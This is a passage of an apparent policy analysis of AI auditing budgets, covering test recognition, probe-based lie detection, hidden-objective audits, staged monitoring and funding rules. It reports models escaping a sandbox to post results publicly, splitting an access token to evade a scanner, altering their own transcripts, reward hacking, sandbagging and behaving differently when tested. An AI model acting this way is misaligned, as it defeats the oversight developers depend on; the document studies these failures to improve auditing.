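Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't make a model's test results worthless.

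The effect of recognising a test seems to vary so much between models that auditors need to measure it for each one. One sentence is enough to tell a model that it is in a test, but convincing it that it isn't is much harder. Access to the model's activations may be worth paying for to do this. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

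### What access, data and computing each buy

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) is the best attempt to quantify the value of access. It measures how well an audit works with different amounts of three resources: access (how far into the model the auditor can see), data (how many queries the auditor can make), and compute (the size of the auditor's own tool).

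A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces activations. An auditor with the lowest level of access sees only the output. The next level adds the numerical scores behind the output. Further levels add the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back towards the input.

In each experiment, a probe stands in for the auditor and learns the task from labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues trained probes with many combinations of the three resources, running each combination 64 times. They scored the probes on examples not used in training, then looked for combinations that gave the same score. If a probe with less access but more data scores equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

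They applied this to three tasks:

| Audit task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a model's fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect manipulated answers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

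The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The probes estimated it for small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries each time. Data and compute mattered most, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently should usually buy more queries rather than negotiate for access.

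In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor might ask about one loan applicant and receive the decision on another. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitutes to look plausible, so a probe given only the yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Access helped at nearly every level, even at the layer nearest the input. But the average score with full access was still poor, at about 0.69.

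The lie-detection task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The probes averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. If people had to label the extra 2,900 transcripts, at a minute each and $200 an hour, the work would cost nearly $10,000, and the probes would still do slightly worse than with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

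These differences in AUROC can greatly change how many lies a probe catches. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would then catch about 30% of lies, compared with about 37% at 0.92 and 72% at 0.98.

Layers beyond the first added 0.01 or less on average, so a developer could provide most of the benefit by revealing one layer. The value of access also depended on the model. With the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where full access added 0.21. On Mistral, unlike the other models, deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing layers.

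The probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on three new kinds of lie. In the first, the model denied knowing something after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In the second, it changed its answer under similar pressure. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the share of lies caught would fall from 83% to about 4%.

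For lies told by changing an answer, two models' scores fell to roughly chance, and more access made the probes worse. More training data also tended to slightly lower the scores on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. An auditor looking for lies that a model tells without instruction therefore can't rely on the 0.98. The auditor should spend part of the budget collecting varied examples before buying more of the same kind.

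### A game with a hidden objective

An earlier experiment tested the effect of access on human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues write that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model from outside did not. People who say auditors need to see inside a model most often have this result in mind, but it comes from only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team had failed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would have been the team without access.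 The experiment also combined access to weights with access to training data, and training data may reveal a planted objective more directly than activations do.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Anthropic's investigator agent found a hidden goal in this same model in 13% of single runs. In another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

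Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench is a much larger comparison, and its results favour black-box methods. The three best tools, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, all worked without access to the model's internals. They used a second model to write many varied prompts and sampled the target in unusual ways, such as having it continue raw text outside the normal chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

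One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of that model, an agent using only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8, and a tool that describes activations in plain language raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

The agents also missed clues from the white-box tools. When they audited a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming tests, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

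AuditBench does not test the main argument for access, though. None of its 14 behaviours disappears when the model recognises a test, so prompts alone could always bring them out. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in a set of models. Its success with black-box tools rose with how often each model mentioned its bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools therefore seem to work best on faults that a model talks about, and they would find less in a deceptive model.

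The black-box tools that did best also require more access than a normal customer account provides. Many developers don't let customers sample a model outside the chat format or write the beginning of its answers. Giving auditors these options would reveal far less than sharing activations, so auditors should probably ask for these options first.

### What interpretability has changed in system cards

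Among Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 has the clearest case of evidence from inside the model changing a conclusion. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated its automated audit. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, especially helping with misuse and following harmful standing instructions. Anthropic concluded that the model might be more likely to take part in harmful misuse in realistic conditions than its tests suggested.

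This made the test results less reassuring without overturning them. Anthropic also offered a more innocent explanation. Asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask in real use. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to check. The suppression had little effect on the model's unstated recognition of tests, so the experiment may have understated the problem.

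For Mythos Preview, the evidence from internals made Anthropic more confident. The company considered the 29% rate of private test recognition low enough that, together with other evidence, it believed it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's unusual behaviour. Such a judgement would be more convincing if developers stated in advance what rate would change their minds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as a limitation of its case for safety, the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

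Interpretability has also helped to explain known misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals represented these actions as transgressive while it was taking them. That points to different training or closer monitoring as the remedy, whereas a model that didn't represent the actions as transgressive would need clearer instructions.

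The biggest recent change in Anthropic's overall assessment was raising its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent disclosures of incidents during cyber evaluations. Logs of what models had done mattered more here than readings of their activations.

Company records and interviews can be just as useful to outsiders. In September 2026, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. For a broader view of how far Anthropic has automated its research, METR now refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information. An auditor with limited funds should therefore not assume that inside access means interpretability. Reading logs also takes less specialised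 skill than training a sparse autoencoder.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers resist this kind of access mainly because it could reveal trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes to protect them by running the model on confidential-computing hardware, which protects data even while a program is using it. Auditors would receive analytical signals through a standard interface without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit would limit what they could take away. This would take time to build, and developers would have to agree on the interface.

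Revealing only one hidden layer might be enough for lie detection and would expose less of the model, though it would not have been enough to detect manipulation. Developers can also let auditors inspect sensitive material and publish only their conclusions, as some embedded evaluators already do. Competitors can already use a model's answers to train their own models, so denying auditors inside access doesn't protect every secret.

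The security objection is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. Apollo's list of minimum access includes full reasoning text, activations, the ability to train the model further, and versions with reduced safeguards. Stolen activations from one audit would be of limited use to a criminal, but a leaked model that no longer refuses harmful requests could be very dangerous. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments for the most sensitive work.

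Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is a sensible default because the developer has already built and secured the tools for its own staff, so the extra risk comes mainly from letting more people use them.

Working in a developer's offices doesn't guarantee such access. Goyal and colleagues note that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved. They could read what its agents had done but couldn't put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same.

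### Small probes and scarce auditors

Goyal and colleagues' probes are arguably a poor substitute for real auditors. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, and two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. A person can ask follow-up questions, read documents and notice something unexpected, while a probe can only predict what it was trained to predict. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might do more with the same resources. They also didn't study access to weights or training data, which was part of what the successful team had in the earlier auditing game.

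Their paper is therefore better evidence about which resource to buy first for a given task than about how much a real audit needs. A rule requiring one hidden layer or 3,000 transcripts would be unwise, especially because the best mix differed even among the four language models.

Skilled staff may be harder to get than access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their interpretability tools in several stages before an agent could use it, because the raw output was too long and noisy. Auditors could share such tools, but someone would still have to recheck them for each new model.

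Concentrating money on a few embedded teams could also leave fewer independent ones. Suppose an embedded team has a 50% chance of finding a fault, while each of five outside teams has a 20% chance. If the outside teams' failures are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 67%. Outside teams also depend less on the developer's goodwill and can publish more freely.

But like repeated runs of one auditing agent, the outside teams may all miss the same fault, in this case because the model recognises all their tests. An embedded team can check for this by measuring how often the model recognises each outside team's tests and how its behaviour changes when it does. If the developer lets the embedded team publish those figures, the outside teams will know which of their clean results to trust and which tests to rebuild.

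## The case for checks during training and after release

Even an auditor with full access to a model can test it at the wrong time. Some people want to move part of the spending on pre-release tests to checks during training and part to checks after release, because a model can do harm long before its release and some faults appear only long after it.

Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend for production. An audit tied to a product launch would never have covered it.

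Other faults are too rare to find before release. Suppose a harm occurs once in 100 million messages. Ruling it out would take 300 million clean trials, which would cost $15 million even at 5 cents each. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, the harm would occur about 25 times on the first day. To find such failures, OpenAI has described using a reasoning model to read real conversations for signs that the user was not helped. This method depends on how users react, so it probably won't reveal harms that the user wanted, such as help with a weapon.

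### What the final checkpoint can hide

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, for example if the model tampers with its successor. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and response to warnings as on the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

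OpenAI had already run into the first of these problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told the model to post some results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, it split an access token in two to get past a scanner. Earlier models had usually given up when they met such barriers, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught the new behaviour.

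OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier sessions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is good evidence for starting with limited use, but weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of failure.

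Training can also make a fault harder to see. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers a model that secretly pursues its own aims. Such a model can escape detection in its final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may have misbehaved less carefully or had reasoning that was easier to follow. Apollo thinks the fault would probably be easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain about this and says nobody has yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments.

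The benefit of testing earlier checkpoints depends on when the fault is most visible. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2% of trials at one checkpoint halfway through training, and later training reduces it to 0.01%. Running 3,000 trials on the final checkpoint gives a 26% chance of finding it, while running 300 on each of ten checkpoints, including the bad one, makes finding it almost certain. But if a fault appears only at the end, in 0.1% of trials, splitting the trials across ten checkpoints gives a 26% chance of finding it, compared with 95% for running all 3,000 on the final checkpoint. A tester can do both for $300 if the trials are short answers, but with long agent runs each plan costs $300,000, so the tester may have to choose.

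Apollo also wants outsiders to inspect training data and review the developer's decisions during training. If a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide the problem. A reviewer could look for this in a log of what staff saw and how they responded, which would expose less sensitive material than the training data. Outsiders can do this work during training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo doubts that the work would save developers money by catching ordinary bugs, because developers know their own systems better than outsiders do.

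### Assessing companies at intervals

METR tried to separate audits from releases altogether when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

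The main weakness of this approach is the time between assessments. If METR repeated the exercise every nine months, a fault that appeared at a random time would exist for an average of four and a half months before the next assessment. METR expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop, but it had only tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The pilot also let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others withdrew. If periodic assessments become normal, they should not include this option, because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to use it.

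### Monitoring as a sampling problem

Monitoring can cover the months between assessments. People can't review everything a model does, so developers set up the review in stages. A cheap classifier checks everything, a stronger model checks what the classifier flags, and people review the few cases that remain. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response, starting with probes on the model's activations.

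Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that could serve as the cheap classifier. They detect a signal inside the model that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Probes have an advantage over monitors that read only text, which an agent may be able to alter. According to Henry, METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

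The following example uses invented figures. A developer's agents run 10 million sessions a week, and 1,000 of them contain a serious fault. The classifier and the stronger model each catch 90% of the faulty sessions they check and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers take five minutes per session, cost $200 an hour, and make no mistakes.

| Stage | Sessions read | Cost per session | Total cost | Faults caught |
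|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10 million | $0.001 | $10,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Stronger model | 100,890 | $0.10 | $10,000 | 810 of 900 |
| People | 1,810 | $16.67 | $30,000 | 810 of 810 |

The developer finds 810 faults for about $50,000, or $62 each. If people read sessions at random, each fault would cost about $167,000 to find. If the stronger model read every session, the developer would find 90 more faults, but each would cost about $29,000, mostly because people would have to check 100,000 flags.

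If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, the cost per fault would triple to $194.

The developer doesn't know that it missed 190 faults, so it has to estimate the number from random samples. The stronger model cleared about 99,000 of the sessions it read, and 90 of those contain faults. If people read a random 3,000 of the cleared sessions, at a cost of $50,000, they should find about three of the 90.

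The other 100 faults are much harder to find, because they are among the 9.9 million sessions that the classifier did not flag. If people read 3,000 of these sessions, they would almost certainly find no faults, and the developer could conclude only that it had missed fewer than about 9,900. It would do better to have the stronger model read 300,000 of the sessions, chosen at random, for $30,000, and pay people another $50,000 to check the 3,000 or so that it flags. If they confirmed three faults, the developer would estimate that it had missed about 110, with an upper limit of about 280.

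That check costs more than the week's monitoring, so the developer might spread it over a month. It also relies on the stronger model catching 90% of the faults that the classifier missed. That figure may be too high if both tend to miss the same faults, so people should still read some sessions that neither flagged. OpenAI has a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the most useful data to evaluate. A developer that samples suspicious sessions more heavily in this way has to correct for this when estimating the total number of faults.

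Human review will become harder to staff as use grows. Reading 1,810 sessions a week takes about four full-time staff. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures use by OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay. If sessions in the example doubled every month for six months, the developer would need about 240 readers, unless it reduced the false alarms.

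Outside auditors can help by testing the monitors themselves. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes checking, among other things, whether the monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a rogue deployment and whether they can be trusted. An auditor could plant 300 known faults and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 270, their true catch rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 87% and 93%.

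Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that monitor was not running at the time. Because OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the attack, detecting that attack in hindsight is an easier test than detecting a new one.

### What monitoring costs in practice

Developers disclose little about the cost of monitoring, and one widely reported figure has become distorted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model to produce output. In September, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) stated more broadly that "OpenAI already spends 20% of compute watching its own systems".

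The 20% therefore applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. In August, its new rules covered training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by Astra. If that work took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted in August that OpenAI had not disclosed the real share. OpenAI said the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

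Even so, a 20% overhead is a lot. If each session in the example cost $1 to run, it would come to $2 million a week, compared with $20,000 for the two automated stages, and would raise the cost per fault found to about $2,500. OpenAI's investigators examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, which probably takes far more computing than the example allows for.

Reviewing old records after an incident can be expensive too. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reported that OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. If it is right, a month of this work costs $15 million, more than METR's estimate for a rigorous two-month assessment.

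### When a changed model needs a new audit

Developers often change a model after auditing it. AISI suggests retesting after significant changes to the system, such as new tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) or the ability to handle longer texts. It also suggests retesting when outsiders develop ways for users to improve the model's performance, so even an unchanged model may need a new audit.

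| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions) | Measured harm rates | Short-answer tests and some agent tasks |
| New tools or longer context | Limits on what the model can do | Agent tasks that use the new feature, and safeguards |
| Fine-tuning | Any finding about behaviour | All automated tests, and any probes |
| Minor version | Any finding, until a comparison shows little change | All automated tests, then others as needed |
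| New outside software for agents | Limits on what the model can do | Tests of dangerous abilities |

A new system prompt can change how often a model gives harmful help. Claude Fable 5.1 did so about ten times as often without standing instructions as it did in the consumer app. A small change in version number can also come with a large change in behavior. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 reacted much more strongly than Fable 5.1 to being told it was in a test.

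A developer that updates its model every week and reruns the $130,000 middle set of automated tests each time will spend about $6.8 million a year. If it instead spends $10,000 most weeks to test only what changed, and runs the middle set once a quarter, it will spend about $1 million.

A change can have effects nobody expected. For example, Anthropic's faulty practice environments rewarded cheating, which also appeared outside the training set. A test limited to the kind of task Anthropic had been training could have missed that.

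Short-answer tests are so cheap that choosing between them is hardly worth the effort. Running the 5,000-prompt benchmark ten times on one new version costs about $2,500, so a developer can rerun it after every update and be selective only about long agent tasks, expert exercises and interpretability work. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near a dangerous capability threshold and for new safeguards, which suggests leaving routine retests to the developer.

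Auditors also need to compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last fully audited version. Ten updates that each raise the harm rate by 15% will together quadruple it, although a tester might not detect any single increase.

### Harms that later checks cannot undo

Monitoring often finds a fault only after it has done some damage. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That was harmless, but instructions for a weapon would spread in the same way. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a problem, and a user can read a dangerous answer much sooner. Tests for severe, irreversible harms should therefore still be run before release, along with safeguards that can block an answer before the user sees it. Late detection is much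 less of a problem for checks during training, which can find a fault before any customer uses the model.

Monitoring is also of little use to a developer that lets people download a model's weights, because it can't see how they use their copies and can't take the copies back. Such a developer should spend nearly all of its audit budget before release. It can still retest the model when better agent software appears, but the results will mainly help people defend against misuse and help the developer make decisions about its next model.

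Privacy limits what outsiders can read. Even AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, makes exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Apollo has suggested a way around a similar problem with secret training data. The auditor writes instructions for a grading model, and the developer runs the model and returns only the scores. This method could also work on customers' conversations. The auditor would have to trust the developer to run the grading model honestly, although planted cases would provide a partial check.

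A developer is less certain to pay for checks it has promised to make later. Once a model is on sale, the audit has much less power to delay it, and the developer has other uses for the money. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for its monitoring, and it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so it will be under pressure to cut the cost. Mowshowitz already sees OpenAI's pilot with outside evaluators as an apparent retreat from the stronger pledge Sam Altman made in September. A developer could make such promises more credible by setting the money aside before release and agreeing to restrict the model if the checks stop.

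## How large the budget should be and who should pay

A developer setting an audit budget before a release could spend a fixed share of its revenue or training costs. It could instead buy a minimum level of assurance whatever the price, or keep spending until another dollar of testing would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

Anthropic and a hypothetical small developer show how far apart these rules can be. The small developer earns $20 million a year and releases one model a year, about the size of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

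### A share of revenue or training cost

The most recent figure for Anthropic's revenue is a run rate of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so it is higher than a growing company's actual sales over the past year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). The examples below use $81 billion, but growth may soon slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*).

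Training costs are less certain. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. That trend is now a poor guide to the cost of a typical release. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for Gemma Scope, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $174 million.

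This figure is an upper limit for most of the models, but not all. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. The figure also leaves out salaries and failed experiments. For the few models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost.

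Estimated the same way, the small developer's model would cost about $750,000 to train. The table assumes that Anthropic releases four major models a year.

| Rule | Anthropic, per year | Small developer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $810 million | $200,000 |
| 0.1% of revenue | $81 million | $20,000 |
| 1% of training cost | $7 million | $7,500 |

Choosing revenue over training cost multiplies Anthropic's budget by more than 100. The small developer's $7,500 would pay for about one short-answer benchmark.

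A fixed share is easy to calculate and hard to argue about later, but neither base tracks how dangerous a model is. Better algorithms can make a model both cheaper to train and more capable, so a budget tied to training cost could shrink while the risk grows. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which did almost equally well in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning can improve a model in ways that pretraining results do not show.

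### What other industries pay

Other industries' fees don't settle which share to use. The figures below are approximate.

| Payment | Base | Share | Anthropic | Small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit of a large US company | Revenue | 0.05% | $40 million a year | $10,000 a year |
| US drug application fee, $4.7 million | $1 billion to develop a drug | 0.5% | $800,000 a model | $3,500 a model |
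| US nuclear regulator's annual fee, $5 million a reactor | $320 million in electricity sales | 1.6% | $1.3 billion a year | $310,000 a year |

The $320 million figure is based on a reactor selling eight million megawatt-hours a year at $40 each. Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely, and $1 billion is a round number.

Financial auditors check a company's records against detailed accounting rules developed over many decades, while AI auditors have few settled rules and often have to invent the test. The largest companies also pay a much smaller share of revenue than 0.05%, because the audit work grows more slowly than revenue. Apple pays its auditor roughly $20 million a year on revenue of about $400 billion, or 0.005%. At that share, Anthropic would pay $4 million.

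The drug fee pays for officials to review the evidence. The company pays separately for the clinical trials that produce it, and a single late-stage trial often costs tens of millions of dollars. Most of an AI audit budget pays for work more like the trials than the review, so 0.5% is far too low a guide for the whole budget.

The nuclear fee pays for continuing oversight, which makes it a better match for an AI model already in use. But a reactor is a fixed machine with well-understood ways of failing, and its owner earns far less from it than Anthropic earns from its models. The fee also excludes what the owner spends on its own safety staff. Applying 1.6% to Anthropic's revenue gives far more money than today's evaluators could spend well.

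### A minimum level of assurance

Suppose instead that every release required the middle set of tests priced earlier, at $870,000, and a level 1 outside audit, at $300,000 to $600,000. Anthropic would pay $4.7 million to $5.9 million a year for four releases, which is less than 0.01% of its revenue. The small developer would pay $1.2 million to $1.5 million for its one release, which is 6% to 7% of its revenue and up to twice what it spent on training the model.

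A uniform minimum is therefore trivial for one company and could put the other out of business. One remedy is to base the minimum on what each model can do. If cheap screening tests showed that the small developer's model was well below every dangerous threshold, the low set of tests, which costs about $57,000, would probably be enough.

If the model failed the screen, the company's small size would be a poor reason to test it less. Similarly, US drug regulators can waive the fee for a small company's first application, but they still require the trials.

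The phrase "whatever it costs" is also a problem when no amount of money would buy the required audit. Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest assurance levels. A regulator that demanded one before release would in effect be banning the model. That may be the right decision for some models, but the regulator should be open about making it.

### Spending until it stops paying

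The remaining rule compares the cost of testing with the harm it prevents. One simple version assumes that each extra dollar finds fewer faults than the last:

loss prevented = L × f × (1 − e^(−B/k))

B is the annual budget, and L is the expected annual loss from faults that an audit could find. The chance that the developer responds to a finding in time to prevent the loss is f. The number k measures how expensive it is to find faults, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of loss when:

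B = k × ln(L × f / k)

Suppose L is $1 billion for Anthropic, f is 0.5 and k is $20 million, which means every $14 million of testing halves the share of faults still hidden. The best budget is then about $64 million a year, or 0.08% of revenue, but all three inputs are guesses.

A hundredfold increase in the expected loss, L, raises the best budget only about sixfold, because most of the easily found faults turn up early. If L were only $100 million, the best budget would be $18 million, and if L were $10 billion, it would be $110 million. This weak dependence is helpful because forecasters disagree so much about the chance of a catastrophe.

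A higher cost of finding faults, k, can increase the best budget or reduce it to zero. With L at $1 billion, raising k from $20 million to $100 million increases the best budget to $161 million. If k is above $500 million, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar spent on auditing prevents less than a dollar of loss.

For the small developer, an expected loss of $2 million and a k of $200,000 give a budget of about $320,000, or 1.6% of revenue. But if the company trained a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and let people download the weights, the best budget using Anthropic's inputs would again be $64 million, over three times the company's revenue. In that case, it should not release the model unless someone else pays for the testing.

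A developer left to itself will tend to spend too little on auditing because other people bear most of the harm. If Anthropic expected to pay for only a tenth of the losses, its best budget would be $18 million instead of $64 million. Liability law or a required minimum budget could close that gap.

The rules work best together. Regulators could require a minimum audit budget that rises with a model's abilities, and developers and funders could use the expected-loss calculation to decide how much to add. A share of revenue is more useful for setting each company's contribution to a common fund than for deciding how much testing a model needs.

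### The cost of waiting

Testing can also delay a release, which may cost a large developer more than the tests. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each day of delay postpones about $22 million in sales. Many customers will buy later, but if Anthropic permanently loses a fifth of the postponed sales, each day costs $4.4 million in revenue and two weeks cost about $62 million, almost as much as the whole testing budget in the example. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic wouldn't have to pay to serve those customers.

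Under the same assumptions, the small developer loses about $1,100 for each day of delay, so it can afford to run tests slowly at the half-price rate for jobs that can wait. Anthropic should usually pay more to finish sooner. If spending an extra $5 million on staff and computing would finish the tests two days earlier, Anthropic would avoid about $8.8 million in lost sales.

Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for a useful product, but it postpones any harm the model would do. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, so large developers will sometimes accept delay. Paying for checks during training avoids much of the delay, because those checks need not hold up the release.

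### Whether more money can buy assurance

All of this assumes that spending more on testing gives a better answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts this for the risk that people lose control of AI. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, so it is premature to talk of "verifying" them.

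If Cotra is right, a larger budget could do harm as well as waste money. A clean report from an expensive audit might persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Cotra still wants much more money and effort to go into developing hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of the resulting evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which evaluators do careful work. Even the Hugging Face report fell short of this standard, because it left out the investigators' prompts and code.

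The expected-loss formula supports this reply. With L at $1 billion, the net benefit of auditing is about $239 million a year when k is $100 million, and about $416 million when k is $20 million. Research that made faults that much cheaper to find would be worth up to $177 million a year to this one developer. As with outside audits, the difficulty is finding people who can do this research.

The objection is also weaker for risks other than loss of control. Testers can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and a well-designed sample can establish an upper bound on how often a chatbot gives harmful answers to similar requests. Developers can therefore buy real assurance about those risks now. For loss of control, they should treat most of the spending as research and be wary of anyone selling certification.

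### What the law requires

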